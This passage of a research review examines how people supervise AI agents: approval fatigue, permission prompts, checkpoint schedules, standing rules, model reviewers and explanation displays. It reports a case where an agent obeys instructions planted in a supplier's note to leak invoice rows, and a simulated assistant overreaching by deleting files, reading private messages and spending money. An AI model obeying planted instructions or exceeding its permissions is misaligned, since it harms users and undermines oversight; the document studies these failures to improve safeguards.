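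A software company could copy this method by occasionally inserting a known error into the work that an agent gives its developers. The company would need the developers' agreement in advance and a reliable way to remove any errors they missed before release. The method is slow, as the hospital needed nine months to test 100 cases, but it measures how people check work they think is real.

### Participants who know that something is wrong

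After the first round of the coding experiment, one participant decided that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second. The researchers had just displayed results that gave this participant good reason to be suspicious, but ordinary users get no such warning. The second-round success rate of 51% may therefore be a better measure of oversight by suspicious people than of everyday oversight.

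Recording people can also change what they do. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had students look for tools among pictures of other objects, both while being filmed and while not. When only 2% of the displays contained a tool, the students missed 30.7% of the tools on camera and 33.4% off camera. On camera, they were more willing to say that a tool was present, but not clearly better at telling displays with a tool from displays without one. The effect is small and only just statistically significant, so cameras alone would not explain a large difference between two studies.

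Participants in the coding experiment had several reasons to be unusually careful, since they wore recording glasses, rated their own thoroughness after every task and encountered many faults. They also had a reason to be careless, because nothing depended on the code. Nobody knows which influence was stronger, so the overall success rate of 39% could be higher or lower than it would be in ordinary work. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, provided the artificial setting affected all conditions similarly.

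### Output that varies

A generative AI system may respond differently each time it gets the same request. If one participant gets an obvious error and another gets a subtle one, a difference in their results may have nothing to do with how well they check. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, encountered this problem in four of their own studies of in-car assistants and image generators. In one, participants gave low scores on a standard usability questionnaire partly because the assistant was slow or made things up. Without the follow-up interviews, the researchers might have blamed the interface.

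Some researchers avoid the problem by recording the agent in advance. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate users, participants oversaw an agent called Operator by watching videos of it completing tasks. Everyone assigned a given task saw the same behaviour, and nobody had to wait. But a recorded agent cannot respond to a correction, so this approach is better for studying whether people notice a problem than whether they can steer the agent away from it.

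Dissanayake and colleagues compromised by controlling whether the agent's first version contained an error, then letting participants ask for changes. This keeps the starting point comparable while leaving the agent responsive. Park and colleagues advise researchers who need a live agent throughout to log delays, invented answers and other failures, so they can later tell whether a participant struggled with the interface or with a bad response.

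### When to interview after an experiment

Interviewing before an experiment helps researchers decide what to test. *Mixed methods in pre-hospital research* calls this a sequential exploratory design. It calls the reverse order, in which interviews help explain the quantitative results, a sequential explanatory design. Interviewing afterwards is most useful when an experiment has produced a clear but unexpected result.

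Kaufman and colleagues ran an experiment and then a think-aloud study. The experiment tested whether explanatory comments help programmers judge assertions, and found no overall benefit. The researchers were surprised by how much worse people were at spotting incorrect assertions than at recognising correct ones. For one function, 92% recognised the correct assertion but only 10% spotted the incorrect one. They therefore asked ten more programmers to think aloud about five functions: the three with the largest gaps in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions, and the two with the smallest.

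The ten programmers often compared an assertion with the function's description clause by clause. This worked well when something was plainly missing, such as a requirement that all the numbers be whole. They relied on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may have misled them, or they may have used it when an assertion was too hard to work through.

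Thinking aloud may also have changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain. The ten programmers were right in 39 of 50 judgements (78%), while the success rates for the same five functions in the experiment suggest that about 56% would have been typical. The two groups contained different people and saw different comments, but having to explain each judgement may well have made the ten programmers more careful. If so, the sessions show how people reason when they are paying attention, and reveal less about the quick, confident mistakes in the experiment.

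Researchers can instead go back to the original participants. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) ran an online experiment on AI support for medical diagnosis, then presented the results to the medical experts who had taken part. It asked them why their ratings of the AI's explanations did not fit the explanations they had written themselves. This is an efficient way to investigate a specific puzzle. But people who have just seen a result may invent a plausible reason for it, so their answer needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone builds a product around it.

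Such interviews seem to be rare. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies of how people use AI explanations. Seventeen combined an experiment with qualitative feedback, but only one of these used interviews. Most of the others added open questions to a survey, which takes much less work but doesn't let researchers ask what an answer meant.

The choice of interviewees matters as much as the timing. *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors* describes a study in which researchers grouped carers by whether a treatment had reduced their depression, then interviewed both groups to find out why. In the coding experiment, the most useful people to interview in depth would be the 16 who caught one silent error and missed the other, because differences in skill cannot easily explain why the same person caught only one. It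 would also be useful to interview participants who produced evidence of an error but did not recognise it. The researchers could replay the recording of that moment and ask what the participant had thought the output meant.

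## Redesigning approvals, checkpoints and permission rules

People in the coding experiment missed most of the silent errors, although they could test the code as often as they liked. More opportunities to check may therefore help little by themselves. Designers have tried changing when an agent prompts people for a decision, what it displays with the prompt, and which decisions people make in advance.

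### Asking too often or too rarely

People who have to approve every action soon stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could avoid it either by confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that takes effort to set up, or by turning off all permission prompts, which is usually unsafe.

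An agent that rarely asks for approval can also cause problems, because an early mistake can carry into later steps. If it picks the wrong week at step 3, it may book a hotel, a transfer and a restaurant for that week before anyone looks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% alone does not show carelessness, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI reviewer blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%), and only 6 testers refused a command that the reviewer would have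 allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who get through 50 prompts may also click through them faster from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product to justify making automated review the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked. Even so, a refusal rate as low as 13.6% shows that prompts of this kind are a weak safeguard.

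Designers have five main options:

- approval of each action
- review by a model, which lets some actions through and blocks the rest or refers them to the person
- standing rules, which the person sets before the agent starts
- intermediate checkpoints, at which the agent pauses so that the person can check several steps together
- intervention during a run, in which the person steps in without being asked

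*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reducing step-by-step supervision moves the work to before and after the agent acts. Someone still has to decide what the agent may do, then check the result and repair any damage.

### Displaying what an action would do

A designer could make each prompt more informative before reducing the number of prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

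Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action and the effect that action would have, given the earlier steps. Here, it would show that the attachment came from the full invoice rows. The prompt links to the recorded events and leaves people to judge whether this breaks the restriction.

The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 people to each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

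| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People refused more safe and more unsafe requests as the prompts became more informative, but they also got better at telling the two apart. If refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit, the pooled figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.26 for the short description and 1.77 for the redesigned prompt.

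Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so this effect may not be real. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the full log or the redesigned prompt.

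People also took twice as long with the redesigned prompt as with the short description. That may be acceptable for 12 requests in a study where half are unsafe, but few people would spend half a minute on each of a hundred mostly harmless ones. The prompt needs software that correctly traces where each file came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 107 of 120 violations. They have not yet tested whether people notice when the explanation is wrong.

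### Deciding when to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for a schedule of checks that would waste as little time as possible. They began with a formative study in which eight people used existing agents for five tasks, including travel planning, image editing and a cooking game. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step did not appeal either, and one participant would have preferred to do the whole task without an agent.

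The participants usually dealt with errors in the same way. They compared the final result with what they had expected (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated the work from there (redoing). In one case, the agent's list of actions said it had selected 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

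In 5 of the 40 trials, however, people failed to identify an error. It was sometimes unclear what counted as an error, such as when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time that checking and repairs will take is:

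T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(i, m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

C(j) is the time needed for the check. P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps since i are right, and V(j) is the expected time still needed after step j if the person follows the best schedule from there. The sum covers every step m that could contain the first error, and F(m) is the probability that it does. If the first error is at m, the person spends D(i, m) finding it and K(m) explaining the correction, and the agent spends R(m, j) redoing the steps from m to j. The person then continues from the last correct step, m − 1. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest total time.

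In an invented example, an agent has two steps left and gets each right 80% of the time. A check takes 10 seconds, examining one step takes 5, and redoing one takes 60. People have to explain every correction whatever the schedule, so K can be left out. If only the second step remains, the expected time is 28.75 seconds. The expected time T with a single check at the end is therefore:

T = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 120 + T) + 0.16 × (10 + 60 + 28.75)

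The first bracket covers an error in the first step, after which the agent must redo both. The second covers an error in the second step only. Solving the equation gives 63.5 seconds. The best schedule changes if the agent is more reliable:

| Chance that each step is right | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.5 s | 63.5 s |
| 95% | 27.9 s | 21.3 s |

In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of a 16-step task, the model put a check after almost every step when the agent got 70% of steps right or fewer, and only one, at the end, when the agent got 99% right. The model also put more checks in stretches where errors were more likely.

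### Testing the checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people, recruited from a university community, supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game. Each person supervised every kind of task under both schedules. The content differed between the two, but the error was in the same place.

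Intermediate checks reduced average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

The time saved would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the comparison covered only runs that contained an error. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and extra checks would only make those runs longer. Participants did one error-free run each, so errors were also unusually common when they formed their preferences. But real runs may contain several errors, which would make early checks more valuable.

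The experiment supports intermediate checks more strongly than the model's exact choice of checkpoints, because no group had checks at regular or random intervals. In simulations, random checkpoints took only slightly longer than the model's schedule when there were about as many of them. A simple rule for how often to check might therefore be nearly as good as the model's schedule.

The model also counts a second of waiting for the agent the same as a second of checking. This is reasonable for a four-minute task, because most people wait at the screen. Someone whose agent runs for three hours will be doing something else, so redoing a step takes less of their attention, but each checkpoint interrupts them.

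The model also doesn't include the harm from irreversible mistakes. Sending an email to the wrong colleague takes a second, but the result can be embarrassing. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should make clear whether an action is reversible.

### Setting rules in advance

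Standing rules could avoid both fatigue and delay. A traveller who never wants an agent to read private messages could say so once. In August 2026, Yan tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry.

Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

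- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding travel insurance for 12 dollars
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a lounge pass for 25 dollars
- reading private messages

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had already sorted the actions into those that could run automatically and those to refer to the participant. It referred ten actions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically for this group.

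| | Approval of each action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when people were asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than review by a model, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. Necessary actions mostly went ahead in all three groups.

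The protection was weak mainly because few rules decided in advance whether an action could go ahead. The 35 people with standing rules made 140 choices, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The assistant therefore kept asking participants for approval, and they usually gave it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

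Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Choosing "ask" expresses a preference for deciding case by case but commits the person to nothing. It blocks an action only if the person later refuses, though it can look like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never".

There are good reasons not to commit in advance. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, and such rules blocked 11 necessary actions in the experiment. But the risk of blocking necessary actions does not explain the choices about private information. Every action involving private information in the simulated day was overreach, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not know what the assistant would attempt, so keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible.

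It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much when asked. Selection could explain part of it, because those who most disliked an action may have chosen "never" and so were not asked about it. But Yan's overall blocking rate includes actions stopped by "never" rules, and people with standing rules still had the lowest rate. Fatigue is also unlikely, since people who were asked to approve every action got more prompts and blocked more overreach. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already been careful, but this is a guess, because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

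In the group with model review, the model referred every case of overreach to the participant but could not block any itself, and participants approved 46.1% of these requests. Anthropic's reviewer can block an action itself, which avoids this weakness but takes the decision away from the user. If Yan's model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the airport ride.

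### How far the experiment's results apply

Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, and their ratings did not differ reliably between designs. A company that relied on these ratings would have missed the difference in what the assistant could do.

However, the blocking rate measures protection against actions outside the assigned task, and participants may still have wanted those actions. All 31 people whose rules produced a prompt about calling the airport approved the call, and so did most people in the other groups. Someone who buys travel insurance because the assistant suggests it hasn't necessarily lost control.

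Participants' earlier answers provide better evidence of a lapse. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want the assistant to do in similar situations. Those with standing rules later received 56 prompts about overreach for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. Some may have had a good reason to change their minds once they saw the details. Overall, actions under standing rules did not match people's earlier preferences reliably better or worse than actions under model review.

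The software first assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people only for the group with standing rules, because it was small. A separate analysis of the original sample gave a similar result, with standing rules blocking 25.0 points less overreach than approval of each action, so the later recruits did not create the difference.

The original sample was split unevenly, with 34 people who approved every action, 44 with model review and only 16 with standing rules. If everyone had been equally likely to join each group, a split this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand times. People who had to set rules may have been more likely to give up, in which case those who stayed could differ from people in the other groups.

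The simulated day had no real consequences and took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. Over several weeks, people might learn to write better rules, and the time saved on prompts might then exceed the time spent on setup. Narrower rules might also work better than the four broad categories. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to one person, the assistant could propose a rule for that recipient only. The interface could also show examples of what "ask" would cover before the user chooses it.

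Experienced developers may have the opposite problem. Anthropic reports that almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some commands, and that many of these rules let nearly anything run. A rule that broad commits the user to a decision but removes most of the protection.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark patterns* are interface designs that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, the study that used recorded videos of an agent, tested whether human supervision helps to avoid them. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. Every task involved a website with a different dark pattern.

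When supervising, people avoided manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four, and less often in two. Averaged across tasks, avoidance rose from 72% to about 85%. It rose most for settings that were harmful by default, from 33.3% to 80.0%. It fell from 40% to 25% when people had to notice that registration was optional.

This shows that a supervised agent can do better than a person working alone, but not how much the supervisor contributed. In an earlier test without supervisors, the same agent avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. An agent can pause at the right moment and still get the wrong answer from its supervisor. In those five tasks, supervisors avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone.

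Supervisors also avoided some manipulation by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. The researchers counted this as success, which is fair if the goal is to avoid manipulation. But under this scoring, a supervisor who stopped every task would have had a perfect score without buying anything.

Interviews revealed the drawbacks. Participants tended to look only at what the agent was doing and overlooked the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Participants also felt less in control when the agent chose between several reasonable products without consulting them.

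The evidence on mental load and sense of control comes from these interviews, not from rating scales comparing the two conditions. People also could not correct the recorded agent, which may have made them feel less in control than they would with a working one.

### Intervening without stopping

Watching an agent is more useful if people can correct it easily. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often could not redirect an agent during a run and had to stop it and start again. Herrmann, in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues for interfaces that let people temporarily change an automated process, which then resumes by itself.

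One of Herrmann's examples is a car that is parking automatically when a group of small children approaches. The driver should be able to make it wait until they have passed, or steer around an obstacle and then return control to the car. Another example is the emergency braking system in lorries, which can brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch the system off and forget to switch it on again. With a button that suspended it briefly, they would not have to remember.

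An intervention therefore differs from an emergency stop, after which someone has to restart the process, and from a standing rule, because it applies only to one case or for a limited time. If people keep making the same intervention, Herrmann recommends changing the system permanently. The Lisbon agent could let the traveller say "only refundable rooms tonight" while it searches, then offer to make that a rule after the third such request.

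Herrmann orders interventions by the mental effort they require. A pause is the easiest, taking over the details is harder, and changing a threshold or rule is harder still, because the person has to anticipate what the change will do. The most demanding interventions affect several connected processes at once. This order comes from a theory of how people plan their actions, and Herrmann acknowledges that no experiments of his own support it.

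He also acknowledges that nobody has built a complete intervention interface, so researchers cannot easily find out whether one would work. He thinks laboratory studies are difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that researchers can't anticipate or reproduce. This seems too pessimistic, since the Delft team reproduced such a problem in a driving simulator, where alternating control let drivers intervene briefly, much as Herrmann describes. Several drivers found the takeovers abrupt, which suggests that designers need to test the return to automation as carefully as the interruption.

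### Which designs have evidence behind them

These studies measured different outcomes, so their results do not produce a ranking.

| Redesign | Outcome tested | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that explain consequences | Unsafe requests approved | Wrong explanations; rare violations |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Completion time when there is an error | Errors people miss; irreversible actions |
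| Review by a model that can block | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked |
| Standing rules | Overreach blocked | Narrower rules; long-term use |
| Supervising an agent by watching it | Manipulation avoided | Tasks stopped needlessly |
| Complete intervention interfaces | None | Whether they work at all |

Some redesigns have proved popular with users or predicted their preferences accurately, but have not been tested for whether they prevent harm. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data they would let an agent share in situations described to them. The researchers then trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time.

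Such a system could greatly reduce the number of prompts, but the accuracy figure measures only how well it predicts what people say they want. Yan's participants approved many actions they had earlier said they would never want. A system trained on their earlier answers would have blocked those actions, while one trained on their approvals would have allowed them. Designers would have to decide which of the two represents the user's wishes, even if the system's predictions became more accurate.

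## Redesigning explanations so that people can act on them

A checkpoint determines when a person looks at an agent's work, but the person may not understand what they see. Many designers therefore add explanations, such as the reason for a choice or a list of the agent's steps. The usual argument is that someone who understands why a system acted can predict what it will do next, spot its errors and correct them. On this view, explanations increase people's control by giving them epistemic access, one of the conditions for effective oversight.

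This can go wrong at several points. Suppose the Lisbon agent explains that it chose a hotel because the hotel is close to a metro station. The traveller may not read the explanation. If they do, they learn why the agent preferred that hotel, but not that it booked the wrong week. If they notice the wrong week anyway, the booking may be non-refundable by then.

Experiments have found problems at each of the earlier points. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues were surprised by how often people spent little time on an explanation. Explanations improve people's sense of understanding more reliably than their measured understanding, although Rong and colleagues report that interactive systems tended to do better on both. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9%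 to 74.6%. They did not help people override incorrect advice, which people did 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

### Explanations that people can edit

One solution is to let people make corrections in the explanation itself. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a prototype called EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders by topic. It compares how common each word is in each folder. For two folders, hockey and baseball, the calculation amounts to:

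odds of hockey = (hockey messages / baseball messages) × (each word's frequency in hockey / its frequency in baseball, multiplied together for all the words)

Suppose the folders are the same size. A message contains "ice", which is six times as common in the hockey folder, and "pitch", which is three times as common in the baseball folder. The odds are 6 × 1/3, or 2 to 1 in favour of hockey. EluciDebug shows the words in a cloud, with more influential words in larger type, beside a chart of the folder sizes. Someone who thinks "ice" has too much influence can reduce its importance. If they cut its ratio from six to two, the odds become 2 to 3 and the message moves to baseball.

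Kulesza and colleagues wanted explanations to be accurate and complete without overwhelming people. They also wanted people to be able to undo their corrections and see even the small effects of them, and the system to always take corrections into account. In their experiment, people using their system, EluciDebug, understood it 52% better than people using a traditional learning system understood theirs, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. But EluciDebug added both explanations and a new way to make corrections, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

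The approach also depends on a simple model. EluciDebug's word cloud represents the calculation that sorts the messages, so editing the cloud changes the calculation. An AI agent, however, can write a fluent account of its reasoning that does not describe how it reached its answer, and editing that account may not change the answer.

### Making people think first

Other designs, known as cognitive forcing designs, try to make people pay more attention to the AI's advice instead of accepting it quickly, for example by withholding some information or asking people to commit to a judgement before they see its recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation and with no AI, in an experiment with 199 people.

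The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance (accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong) compared with the ordinary explanations. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose between these designs by user ratings would probably reject the most protective one. The benefit was greater, on average, for people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking.

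Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives a different reason why people accept bad advice. Checking an explanation takes effort, and people may reasonably skip it if it is as much work as doing the task themselves. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of the evidence.

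*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong et al., 2025) tested partial explanations, which leave people something to work out. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In a second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both studies, people received an AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

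Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more from explanations. The result fits the effort account better, since a full explanation probably leaves people less to work out when they check a path or a sentence. If the main problem were that complete explanations make people lazy, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance more. For the Lisbon agent, the effort account suggests placing the requested dates next to the booked dates, so that people can check them in a second or two.

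### Displaying an agent's steps

An agent's work is usually harder to check than a short path, because the record of its steps can run to many pages. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such records to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and lists its actions with summaries and screenshots.

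In the first study, people used the agent for three set tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed the log, which showed three items added to a food order, but only two were in the basket.

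The second study tested three ways of summarising the steps: a flowchart, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification". The specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests. People recognised the problem with 9 of 23 wrong answers when they had the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

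People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's method seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because a sensible sequence of steps looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full list of steps and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four. (The counts of errors caught and correct answers rejected below follow from the averages in the paper.)

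| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught no more errors with the new display than with the original. They seemed to catch them faster, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference includes zero. With the original display, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. A satisfaction survey would record this kind of harm as a success, but the finding comes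 from only 11 missed errors with each display and needs repeating.

The new display may have increased confidence because it put a green tick beside each requirement that was met according to the agent's own record. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand and deliberately kept the agent's mistakes, so a requirement could get a tick even if the agent had not met it.

Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a benefit of the new display, since people at home would be less willing to do the work twice.

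### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

People can't always check an AI's answer by redoing the work. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had enough background to follow an explanation but probably not enough to check the answer. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

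| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell whether it is correct. Their figures give limited support to this conclusion, because people who saw the full trace made the right judgement as often as those who saw both sides, 60.4% of the time. People who saw only the answer were right 53.8% of the time.

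The paper also states that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In its results, this share was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% with the four kinds of explanation.

The comparison between one-sided and two-sided arguments is more useful. People accepted 58% of wrong answers when the explanation argued only for the answer, and 47% when it also argued against it. This gap could be due to chance, since there were only about 100 judgements of wrong answers for each display. But the effect is plausible, because an argument against the answer gives people a specific reason to doubt it. Even so, 60% is not much better than guessing.

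Other experiments also suggest that explanations help when they contain a reason to doubt an incorrect answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

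Plans can mislead people in the same way explanations can. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary, but plans that only seemed plausible led people to trust the agents when they should not have.

### Fixing a step where the fault appears

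Someone who does find an error still has to get the agent to fix it. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with agents that clean data, train statistical models and write up the results. In its formative study, seven data scientists used two AI tools while thinking aloud. They struggled to tell what stage the work had reached and which steps needed a closer look. To request a repair, they had to search the log and copy the relevant parts into a chat. Some wanted to step in during a long run, but one had to "wait until all the work was done".

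MUSE is an AI agent that monitors another agent. It divides the other agent's log into stages, which people can view at five levels of detail, from a title to the underlying code, and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. In the paper's example, the working agent deletes every row of sales data that has a missing value. The user opens the warning, asks why the step is a problem and learns that some of those rows could still be useful. The user then chooses "Keep rows with partial history" from three suggested repairs. Users can also drag a step into the chat to ask about it, or select a result and have MUSE check it.

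Chen and colleagues compared MUSE with the raw log and with an interface that provided layered summaries and warnings. That interface found problems in the same way as MUSE, but people had to open a separate editor to inspect or fix them. Fifteen people took part, five with each version, and each did two tasks of up to 30 minutes each.

| | Raw log | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
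| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 min | 18.6 min | 17.0 min |
| Average number of warnings fixed | No warnings | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Confidence in the result (1–7) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

People with MUSE were significantly faster than those with the raw log, but not than those with summaries and warnings (p = 0.875). The MUSE group received about as many warnings as the summaries-and-warnings group but, able to fix them in place, fixed more than three times as many (p = 0.012). MUSE users also agreed more strongly than either of the other groups with the statement "I felt in control of the workflow execution".

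The extra repairs did not increase the number of successful tasks, which was 9 out of 10 in both groups. Some warnings may have been false alarms or concerned problems too small to matter. With only ten tasks per version, the study could also have missed a real improvement.

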